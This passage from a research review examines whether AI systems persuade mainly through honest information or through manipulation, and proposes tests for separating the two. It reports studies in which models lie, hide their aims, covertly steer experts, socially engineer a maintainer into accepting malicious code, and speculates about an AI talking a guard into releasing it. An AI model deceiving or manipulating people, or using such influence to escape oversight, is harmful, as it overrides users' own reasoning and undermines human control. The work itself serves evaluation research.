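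Shen and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in which a model given a few demographic details about its opponent was markedly more persuasive than human debaters. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the details from any advantage the model had without them. In AISI's experiments with more than 76,000 people, published in *Science* in 2025, personalisation made models only slightly more persuasive.

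Tailoring can help only if different messages work on different people and the system can tell which works on whom. Suppose half of Dana's fellow customers respond best to deadlines and half to flattery. The right message raises a customer's chance of buying the fund by 25 percentage points, and the wrong one by 5.

| What the assistant does | Average increase in purchases |
|---|---|
| Sends everyone the deadline | 15 points |
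| Tailors the message and guesses right 60% of the time | 17 points |
| Tailors the message and is always right | 25 points |

An experimenter who observed the second assistant would report that tailoring adds only 2 points. This would be true of that assistant, but a better judge of people could gain more from tailoring. If everyone responded equally to deadlines, however, tailoring would add nothing, even for an assistant that understood each customer perfectly.

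If personalisation has only a small average benefit, people may be alike in what influences them, or the system may be bad at telling them apart, and the average alone doesn't show which. Similarity between people would put a lasting limit on what understanding them can add, but the system's weakness could disappear as models improve.

The kind of information the system has about a person probably matters too. In the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, demographic details and personality scores hardly improved the forecasts. In MindGames, o3 learned what the listener knew about the decision in front of her and what she wanted from it, and its success with people acting on their own values rose from 43% to 94%. The size of that increase is very uncertain because there were so few games and the result was no longer significant when the researchers relaxed their exclusions. Still, knowing that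 Dana hasn't looked at the fees would plausibly help an assistant more than knowing her age and how outgoing she is.

### Memory, longer contact and better planning

An assistant with a memory may already know what a user knows and values. If Dana has discussed her savings with it for a year, it doesn't have to work out what she wants from scratch, and it is more like the persuaders who could see the listener's knowledge and values. o3 did well against the rational program when it could see that information and badly when it couldn't. Memory, an ordinary product feature, could therefore partly remove this weakness even if the model got no better at understanding people.

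Better planning might close more of the gap between understanding people and steering them. A persuader in MindGames has to ask questions before it shares information, remember the answers, and stop once it has said enough. Developers want models to do similar things when they write software or handle a customer's complaint, so they may make models more persuasive without intending to. o3's failure in 2025 is weak evidence that current models would fail too. If current models succeeded, that would support the view that o3 failed because it planned poorly, since a general improvement would have supplied what it lacked.

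Longer contact might also strengthen influence in another way, because Gausen says the effects of repeated exposure can build up. In a month-long AISI experiment with 3,500 people, researchers adjusted how strongly models encouraged users to treat them as companions. People came to want the AI's company more but enjoy it less, and they became most attached to models that sought a relationship only moderately. The researchers varied the models' manner and the amount of contact, but not how well the models understood each person. A system could therefore gain influence over Dana with time without understanding her thinking any better.

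Most of the evidence that understanding matters little also concerns averages. A company may be satisfied if the same facts persuade half of its listeners, but an agent that needs one particular person's cooperation has to persuade that person. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions a test that summer in which a model, trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. If the maintainer refused, arguments that work on most people would be of little use, and the model would have to find out what would change his mind.

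## Whether manipulative methods work better than honest persuasion

A model that has worked out what would change the maintainer's mind may still have a choice of methods. If its code fixes a real flaw, it can show him the flaw. It could instead invent a security emergency. Manipulation makes a system more powerful only if methods like the invented emergency get results that true reasons don't.

Manipulation could work better than honest persuasion either by moving people further towards the same conclusion than good arguments would, or by moving them towards conclusions that no good argument supports. An honest comparison of fees makes Dana less likely to buy the high-fee fund, so anyone trying to sell it to her gains from misleading her, even if lies are generally no more persuasive than facts.

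A fair test would keep the persuader, the audience and the goal the same and change only the method. Few experiments do this. Most measure how much AI persuades people by any method, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from honest persuasion.

### Persuasion through information

The largest of these experiments, published by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, suggest that AI persuades mainly with facts, or with statements that look like facts. These are the AISI experiments in which personalisation made little difference. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The researchers then compared their opinions with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. They also gave the models different strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral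 values. According to AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 27% more so than when simply told to persuade.

Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that the gain from size was about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Two versions of one leading model, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

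The models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that the researchers checked nearly half a million claims and found that the arguments with the most information tended to be the least accurate. AISI warns that the study doesn't show that the errors made the arguments persuasive. For example, a model that knows 15 solid facts about a housing policy can make 10 claims that are all true, but if it makes 30, the other 15 will be less reliable. If people respond to the number of claims, the longer argument will be more persuasive and less accurate, even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones.

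Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people. Their experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations about UK policies, they moved people's attitudes by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm moved attitudes by 6.9 points, and AI moved them by about 13. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI's instructions and see what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the AI's lead over them to 4.1 points.

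The AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so the false ones seem to have helped too. Listeners rarely noticed the false claims, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

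These are only correlations, because nobody randomly assigned the persuaders to be accurate or inaccurate. But they suggest that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. If so, lying mainly helps people who have few true claims to make.

The AI's advantage may not come entirely from honest persuasion, even when its claims are true. It made 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or about one every 23 seconds, and listeners can hardly check that many. Hackenburg and colleagues considered whether this pace leaves people no time to think of objections. If it did, they expected the AI's effect to fade faster than that of human persuaders, but it didn't. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

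Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. AI is therefore almost certainly very persuasive in conversations people have agreed to have, but none of these experiments compares honest methods with manipulative ones.

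### Adding manipulative tactics

Akbulut and colleagues came closer, because they varied how often the AI used manipulative cues such as false urgency. Their nine studies, with 10,101 people, covered three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries (the UK, the US and India). In each study, they randomly split participants about equally among three conditions.

| Condition | What participants saw | Gemini 3 Pro's instructions | Replies with at least one cue |
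|---|---|---|---|
| Cues requested | A chat | Pursue a hidden goal, using manipulative cues | 30.3% |
| Cues not requested | A chat | Pursue a hidden goal without deceiving or inventing misinformation | 8.8% |
| Control | Cards that favoured one option | None | Not applicable |

Participants believed the tasks involved small amounts of real money. In the policy studies, people discussed a proposal and could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could stake a bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements, one of which worked better but had more side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

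For each topic, the researchers counted how many people strengthened their original view, switched sides, took a free step such as signing the petition, or committed money, for 12 outcomes in all. Chatting with the AI had more effect than reading the cards on most of the policy and finance outcomes. But asking the AI to use manipulative cues usually made no detectable difference. The study reports a clear advantage from these cues on only two outcomes: more people strengthened their view about the funds, and more people switched to the other supplement.

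Health was another exception, in the opposite direction. People who talked to the AI without the requested cues were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest the cards were unusually convincing in the health studies because they looked like user reviews. Gemini's safety training may also have made it duller to talk to about health, where people found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable.

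Appeals to fear or guilt may even have backfired, since people were less likely to do what the AI wanted in conversations where it used them. People were more likely to change their beliefs when the AI maligned other people or cast doubt on the sources around them. However, the AI may have used fear and guilt because someone was already resisting. The researchers also tested many such correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so a few may be due to chance.

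This study's design can't show that manipulation adds nothing to honest argument, mainly because neither version of the AI was honest. Both had a hidden goal and argued for one side, which counts as manipulation on the view of Susser and colleagues. The study compared a version that used few of the eight cues with one that used more.

The studies did not include an AI that states its goal openly, gives sound reasons and mentions the drawbacks. If such an AI would have changed 20% of people's minds, and each of the secret advocates changed 35%, then manipulation had a large effect, but comparing the two secret advocates would show no difference. The control group can't substitute for an honest AI, because reading cards differs from talking to an AI in many ways besides honesty. In the finance studies, for example, the AI may have done better because it could answer questions about the funds.

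The outcome measure can't separate the methods either, since it mixes the effects of honest and manipulative messages.

The two AI conditions also differed less than they appear to. Each conversation had at least five replies. If every reply in the restrained condition had an independent 8.8% chance of containing a cue, about 37% of those conversations would contain at least one, compared with about 84% in the other condition. The true figures may be lower because cues probably cluster in certain conversations, but many people in the restrained condition must still have encountered some manipulation. The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, while both outcomes on which requesting cues helped came from finance and health, so we don't know how many more cues people saw in those cases.

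The safest conclusion is only that when Gemini 3 Pro already had a hidden goal, telling it to use these eight cues rarely added an effect large enough to detect.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this. In the study, 233 people imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or facing an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again.

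| Agent | What it tried to do | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful way of coping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Help the user | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | Secretly promote a harmful option | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative with a list of tactics | The same, using established psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The study's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, including 35.8% for the neutral agent, but the gap is large either way. However, this gap is between agents with different goals. The neutral agent tried to help people choose well, rather than sell the harmful option by honest means. The study's result on tactics matches that of Akbulut and colleagues, since giving an agent a list of psychological tactics did not increase the share of harmful choices. The list may have made people more suspicious, because 28.9% of those who discussed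 purchases with the agent that had it mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the other manipulative agent. That other agent still had some tactical guidance, because its instructions told it to consider weaknesses in the user's personality.

The study does show that manipulative agents could promote options an honest adviser could hardly have recommended, at least to people who were not spending their own money. One of the harmful purchases, for example, was a product that might not exist, available only by pre-order from the supplier's own website and with few or no reviews.

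### Permission to lie

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came closest to directly comparing honest and dishonest methods, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued either for or against the theory. The researchers later checked the theories and classified 91% as false, so the facts nearly always supported the case against the theory.

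Three of the experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. Two versions were allowed to lie, and further training had also removed the safeguards from one of these. The third was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against | False claims, for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
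| Safeguards removed, free to lie | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% and 11.8% |
| Standard, free to lie | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% and 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% and 4.0% |

When the models were free to lie, they promoted the theories about as effectively as they argued against them. Telling the model to be truthful made it more than 60% less effective at promoting them, but did not significantly change how well it argued against them. Lying seems to have helped because it let the model make a strong case for something false. There is less evidence about whether lies would strengthen a case that is already good, because the standard model told few lies when it argued against a theory, even when it was allowed to. The version without safeguards told more lies but was no more effective.

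The truthful version could still be dishonest. When it argued for a theory, it kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or roughly 7.6 points, mainly by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to. Often it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average.

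These results resemble Dana's case, where the misleading selection of facts sold the fund better than the honest comparison but less well than the invented deadline. The comparison with Costello and colleagues is rough, because the model may have argued willingly only for the theories with the best evidence. Still, a rule against false statements evidently allows a good deal of manipulation.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and lowered belief in them by 14 points, while the other three models raised it.

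| Model | False claims when it promoted a theory | Average rise in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 points |

Of the three models, the one that lied least was the most persuasive. If falsehood itself persuaded people, one would expect the reverse. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the margins of error overlap.

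True arguments had other advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. When a second conversation corrected the lies, belief fell below where it had started. That correction came immediately and addressed each false claim, which rarely happens when people are misled outside an experiment.

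### Hiding the aim

A persuader can also hide its aim without saying anything false. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether this concealment makes persuasion more effective. They had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a large catalogue and randomly marked one book in five as sponsored.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share of people who chose one |
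|---|---|
| Listed them first in search results | 22.4% |
| Listed them first in a chat | 26.8% |
| Had the AI promote them, without telling people | 61.2% |
| Had the AI promote them, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Had the AI promote them and conceal that it was doing so | 40.7% |

Telling people about the promotion made little difference. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the true effect could be as large as about 12 points. About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance, so the promotion added about 41 percentage points when the AI made no effort to hide it and about 21 when it did. The effect was smaller largely because the AI had to limit some of its best methods to appear neutral. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats to the other books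 and describing them flatly. But concealment did make the bias harder to detect, as 14.6% of people noticed any, compared with 22.3% when the AI didn't try to hide the promotion.

So the AI's persuasiveness didn't come from hiding its aim. But the version with the warning didn't use honest persuasion either, since it disparaged the other books just as much. Like Janice's father, it used pressure that people could have recognized as pressure. The experiment also can't show whether the AI could sell people bad books, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were probably as good as the rest. People were about as willing to keep them instead of taking a dollar as people in the other conditions were.

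Secrecy has another disadvantage in ordinary use, where people choose what to talk about. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

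The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21.

The covert campaign had few chances to work. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw a mention. Rarity doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.09 points among people the campaign did reach. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings also received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

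A passing mention is probably just a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 words from the AI in the open one. The experiment therefore compares a few hidden remarks with a long argument, which wasn't necessarily honest. Velez and colleagues reduced this problem in another test by paying people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly favoured social media in some of the conversations. The hidden slant had about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, relative to the normal spread of opinion, and more than half of that effect remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently work when the subject is sure to come up.

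Users seem to have sensed the covert campaign, despite its restraint. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make the chatbot argue harder, but then more people would notice. It could also train the model to persuade, rather than only changing its instructions as this experiment did.

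An AI agent's hidden preference had much more influence over experts at work. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study that Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate a policy with the help of an AI coding agent. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, the policy was an advice scheme for the farms in a fictional cooperative, and the specialists had to recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four decisions with two defensible answers each, such as how to measure productivity. For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer.

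The specialists chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Small choices like these can determine a larger one. Knowing which way the agent leaned on the four decisions was enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Afterwards, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

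The study is small, and Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Participants may also have been reasonable to follow the agent, since both answers were defensible and disagreeing took effort. But the study is good evidence that an AI system doesn't need lies, guilt or false deadlines to settle a question that the evidence leaves open. It is unclear whether the secrecy contributed, because no group knew about the agent's leaning. The bookshop results suggest that telling people about it might not have changed much.

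Influence over months may work without arguments. Gausen treats relationship-seeking as a separate form of influence, alongside deception and persuasion. In AISI's month-long experiment, participants increasingly wanted a companion that they enjoyed less. Many people would probably reject that change if they foresaw it, which makes it a better candidate for manipulation than much of what the other experiments measure. A test that records opinions after one conversation would miss it.

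### Persuading people against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI will do no better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. These are the cases that matter most for safety. An experiment to test this forecast would have to compare AI with trained human persuaders, record what people do as well as what they think, and involve an action that is bad for them. Most of the evidence has at most one of these features.

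| Experiment | Were there trained human persuaders? | Did people take a real action? | Was it against their interests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy attitudes | Yes | No | No |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Yes | Yes, giving up to £1 | Unclear |
| Akbulut and colleagues | No | Yes, with small sums | Unclear |
| Sabour and colleagues | No | No, the choices were imaginary | Yes |
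| Costello and colleagues | No | No | The beliefs were mostly false |
| Salvi and colleagues | No | Yes, choosing a book | Probably not |
| Velez and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | No | Yes, choosing a method | No |

The donation experiment comes closest. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. This is strong evidence that AI is better than trained people at getting others to act, at least in text and for small sums. But giving a few pence to a children's charity does not go against most people's interests.

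The experiment by Sabour and colleagues has the opposite strengths. Its manipulative agents moved people towards choices that were plainly bad for them, but the choices were imaginary and there was no human salesman for comparison. Together, the two experiments cast doubt on the forecast but don't refute it. AI's advantage over experts seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver, while a human fraudster may rely more on building trust, applying pressure or speaking to the victim in person. But the experiments with conspiracy theories suggest that AI can produce plenty of persuasive information even when the facts are against it.

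Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could give each participant a few pounds and a choice between two savings plans, one clearly worse, and have AI systems and professional salespeople try to sell the worse one. Half of the persuaders in each group would have to be open about their aim and describe both plans fairly, and the researchers would repay everyone's losses at the end. Comparing the success rates of the AI systems and the salespeople would test Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, and comparing those of the honest and unrestricted persuaders would show how much manipulation adds.

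## How a capability taxonomy can keep the abilities apart

If an AI system sold the worse savings plan just as often when limited to honest methods as when allowed any method, it would be a good persuader that gained nothing from manipulation. Few published schemes for classifying AI abilities have a category for that result. Some group all social skills together, and others define the dangerous ability by how much people change, regardless of what changed them.

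### How existing schemes divide the field

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes one of the broadest taxonomies, which tries to cover all of intelligence with ten faculties. Eight are basic, such as memory and reasoning, and two combine the basic ones. One of the combined faculties is social cognition, which includes both interpreting social information and responding to it appropriately. A system's score on a faculty is the share of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that interprets social information well but responds to it badly could therefore get the same middling score as one with the opposite strengths, unless testers also report the narrower abilities within the faculty.

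Burnell and colleagues classify systems by what they accomplish rather than how they do it. This classification can still cover manipulation, which most philosophers define by how it influences people. Testers can ignore what happens inside the system and still record what it does to the person, such as whether it gave her a reason or a false deadline. The proposal also suits manipulation well because it treats propensities as a separate subject and recommends testing a whole system, including its tools, since the bare model may behave differently from the product.

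The OECD lists "Social interaction" and "Manipulation" separately among its nine domains of AI capability. "Manipulation" there means handling physical objects, as a robot's hand does, so the two domains don't separate manipulating people from understanding them.

Taxonomies that cover only influence make finer distinctions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) separates understanding and planning from "performing", which means carrying out the deception through persuasion or tool use. Teaching and negotiation use the same persuasive skill, as the survey notes, so a high score for performing is not evidence of deceptive ability in particular.

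Gausen divides influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, with separate experiments for concealment and attachment. AISI's review of its research also reports separately on what models can infer and how well they persuade. Gausen's division leaves out prediction, which is reasonable because an unseen forecast doesn't influence anyone. She adds that the three abilities often work together, for example when a system lies to win someone's trust and then uses that trust to persuade them.

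The schemes used to decide when a model is dangerous tend to draw the fewest distinctions between abilities. Google DeepMind (2026) has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could lead to severe harm. That wording doesn't mention the means, so a model could presumably reach the threshold with accurate arguments. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, also treats manipulation and social influence as one capability. This makes sense for Linch's main worry, an AI takeover, because if an AI system convinces a guard to let it out, the result is the same whichever method it used. It is less helpful for another of Linch's worries, that people will come to believe false things, since honest persuasion should usually make that less likely.

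### Seven abilities and their tests

Researchers can test some of these abilities separately on the same material. *PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Each discussion included one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't. In the forecasting test, a model read the original post and one reply, then chose which of four descriptions matched the belief, emotion or intention that the poster would express next. In the other test, the model read both replies and rated how persuasive each one was, and the higher-rated reply counted as its choice.

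DeepSeek V4-Pro was better than two earlier DeepSeek models at all three kinds of forecast, and got 80% of the beliefs right. But it was the worst of the three at picking the persuasive reply. It was right 62% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. The best of the three got 69%, but the test had only 200 discussions, so the gap could be chance. The successful replies were also 56% longer on average, so a model could do fairly well by picking the longer one. People wrote all the replies, so neither test shows whether a model can predict the effects of replies it writes itself.

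The list below draws on such tests but is new as a whole. The last column gives the origin of each item.

| Ability | Test | Comparison | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring traits | Read someone's messages and estimate, say, how well she understands fees | Her score on a quiz, and a guess from her age and sex | AISI studies inference; this test is new |
| Predicting behaviour | Forecast what she will do if nobody intervenes | A forecast that treats everyone as average | New in this form |
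| Predicting responses to its own messages | Forecast the effect of several messages before testers send them to random groups | The measured effects, and a forecast that all the messages work equally well | Adapted from Zamani and colleagues and Shen and colleagues |
| Choosing messages to reach a goal | Pick a message for each person from a fixed list of honest ones | A random pick, and the best single message for everyone | Adapted from Zamani and colleagues and the MindGames experiments |
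| Using means that bypass reasoning | Pursue one goal by any means | The same system limited to honest means | New; closest to the experiments on conspiracy theories |
| Hiding its aim | Have people say what they think the system wanted | The same system without instructions to hide its aim, and a system with no aim | Adapted from the e-book experiment |
| Sustaining influence over time and across many people | Pursue the goal for weeks, with some people who know each other | A single conversation, and equal contact without memory | Time: AISI and the eight-week covert campaign; groups: new |

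The comparisons matter because a raw score can overstate an ability. A system that predicts that no customer will move her money is correct for 90% of customers like Dana, but it has only learned what most of them do. Similarly, if 15% of people say that a chatbot with a hidden aim was biased, and 10% say so about a chatbot with no aim, the 10% are false alarms, and only about 5 points of the 15% reflect real detection.

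The message-choosing test uses a fixed list of honest messages so that a system can't do well by lying. The hundreds of issues in AISI's persuasion experiments suggest how large such a list could be. Testers should also reverse the goal for half of the people. A system that can steer people will sell the fund or put them off it, as instructed, while one that only recognises popular messages will pick the same ones for both goals.

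A model can influence people by what it does as well as what it says. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies, describes a test in which a model has to give another agent a particular belief using only actions. The test compares cases where the belief is true with cases where it is false. An assistant with access to Dana's files could mislead her by moving the fee schedule to a folder she never opens, so a test that covered only its messages would miss some ways of influencing people that bypass their reasoning.

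Reaching many people depends partly on computing power, since a system can hold a million separate conversations if someone pays for them. It takes a separate ability when those people talk to each other, because the system has to keep what it tells them consistent. If the assistant tells Dana that the fund closes on Friday and tells her sister that it closes on Tuesday, one phone call between them will reveal the contradiction.

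Gausen ranks five ways of studying influence roughly by cost: checking whether models refuse to influence people, running conversations with simulated users, having experts try to provoke bad behaviour, examining records of real use, and running randomised trials with people. Existing records may be enough to test the first two abilities in the table. The other abilities need randomised trials, because how well a message works depends on who receives it, how long the contact lasts and where it takes place.

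### The gain from manipulation

The gain from manipulation is how much larger a system's effect on people is when it may use any means than when it may use only honest ones, given the same people and the same goal.

If the assistant's goal is to sell Dana the fund, its best method is the false deadline, after which 35% of customers like her move their money. After an accurate comparison of fees, 6% do, so the gain is 29 percentage points. Compared with silence, the deadline adds 25 points and the comparison takes away 4, which gives the same 29-point difference. The gain is larger than the efficacy of the deadline itself because the accurate comparison reduces sales.

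The result depends on what counts as honest.

| What the honest version may do | Customers who move their money | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| It must compare the fees accurately | 6% | 29 points |
| It may also say nothing about the fund | 10% | 25 points |
| It may say anything that is literally true | 22% | 13 points |

The last rule allows misleading selection of facts, so it isn't really a rule of honest persuasion. A company that wanted its product to look harmless might still prefer it, because the company could then report a gain less than half as large without changing the product. Anyone who publishes a gain therefore needs to state which rule they used.

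The gain from lying also depends on the assistant's goal. Suppose the goal is to keep Dana out of the fund. The honest comparison already cuts the share of people who join to 6%, and a made-up scandal would cut it to 5%, so the gain from lying would be 1 point. Because the figure depends on both the goal and the group of people, a developer can't measure it once and treat it as a fixed property of the model.

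In theory, the gain from allowing dishonest messages can't be negative. Honest messages are a subset of all messages, so a system that always chose the most effective message would do at least as well with the full set. Real systems can do worse because they don't always choose the most effective message. A clearly negative result would mean that the system chose its methods badly, as Gemini 3 Pro may have done when it appealed to people's fear and guilt in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues.

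### An experiment to measure it

The experiment with two savings plans could measure the gain from manipulation if researchers built four versions of the AI salesperson from the same model. Two would state their aim at the start and two would hide it. In each pair, one version would use only honest methods and the other could use any method. A fifth group of participants would choose a plan without talking to any version. The whole gain is the difference in results between the honest version that states its aim and the unrestricted version that hides it. The other two versions would show how much of the gain comes from hiding the aim and how much from the methods.

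All four versions should write about the same amount, since AI seems to persuade largely through the quantity of information it provides. Researchers would also have to check the transcripts, because a model may mislead people even when told to be honest, or refuse when told to use any means. Akbulut and colleagues compared their language-model judge's ratings with 5,401 from crowd-workers and some from experts, but only for conversations about public policy, so a study of savings would need its own comparison. To measure propensity as well, researchers could add a version with the sales goal but no instructions about methods.

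The number of participants a study needs depends on the size of the gain. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16 × p(1 − p)/d² people for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, where p is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them. For Dana's gain, p is 0.205 and d is 0.29, so about 30 people per group would be enough. Sabour and colleagues found differences of around 30 points with only 233 people in total. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,400 people per group. If manipulation raised the share of people who hand over their life savings from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, detecting that tenfold rise would take more than 100,000 people per group.

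Nobody could ethically run that last experiment. Akbulut and colleagues argue that deliberately causing participants real harm is indefensible. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised their work. At the end, participants watched a video and read a text explaining the deception, then took a compulsory comprehension quiz. An experiment on the gain could use the same precautions.

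Consent is a harder problem. People who were told that the AI might lie about a deadline would be on their guard, so researchers could tell participants only that the study might mislead them in some way. Researchers would probably also have to exclude people who were in debt or distress. A real manipulator might seek out those people, so the experiment could understate how much the manipulator would gain from them. Small stakes could instead lead the experiment to overstate the gain.

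The results might not apply in other countries either. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK and the US. Researchers also couldn't ethically spend a year making people dependent on a companion app to see what they would then agree to. For cases like that, they have to rely on records of real use and on simulated users, neither of which can give a reliable figure for the gain.

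### Four imagined systems

The table scores four invented systems from 0 (no ability) to 3 (very capable). The election forecaster estimates how each district will vote, based on polls and past results. The tutor teaches maths, remembers each pupil's mistakes, and runs on a small model trained on little except lessons. The companion app chats with lonely people, and its developer has tuned it to keep them talking. The general agent has a memory, an email account and long-term goals.

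| Ability | Election forecaster | Tutor | Companion app | General agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring traits | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting behaviour | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Predicting responses to its own messages | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Choosing messages to reach a goal | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Using means that bypass reasoning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hiding its aim | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sustaining influence over time and across many people | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
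| *Propensity: does it manipulate in ordinary use?* | No | Rarely | Often | Depends on its goals and instructions |

A scheme that covered only the first four abilities would rank the tutor highest, with 11 points against 10 each for the companion app and the agent. That ranking would be accurate about skill, since a good tutor needs these abilities as much as a manipulator does, but it would be a strange ranking of danger. Adding up all seven rows isn't much better, since the tutor gets 15 points and the companion app 17. The two differ mainly in their scores for bypassing reasoning and hiding the aim, and in what they do every day.

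The forecaster's scores of zero mean only that it can't manipulate anyone by itself. As with Scientist AI, somebody could connect it to a program that writes and sends false rumours, and testers would then have to score the combination as a new system.

The companion app doesn't need to be especially clever. If users stay longer when it says that it will be lonely without them, training will reinforce such messages, and few users will guess why the app sends them. Shen and colleagues treat this kind of undisclosed objective as central to manipulation. They also look for exploitation of weaknesses and messages aimed at a particular person. The app could have all three features, although Shen and colleagues don't require every one in every case.

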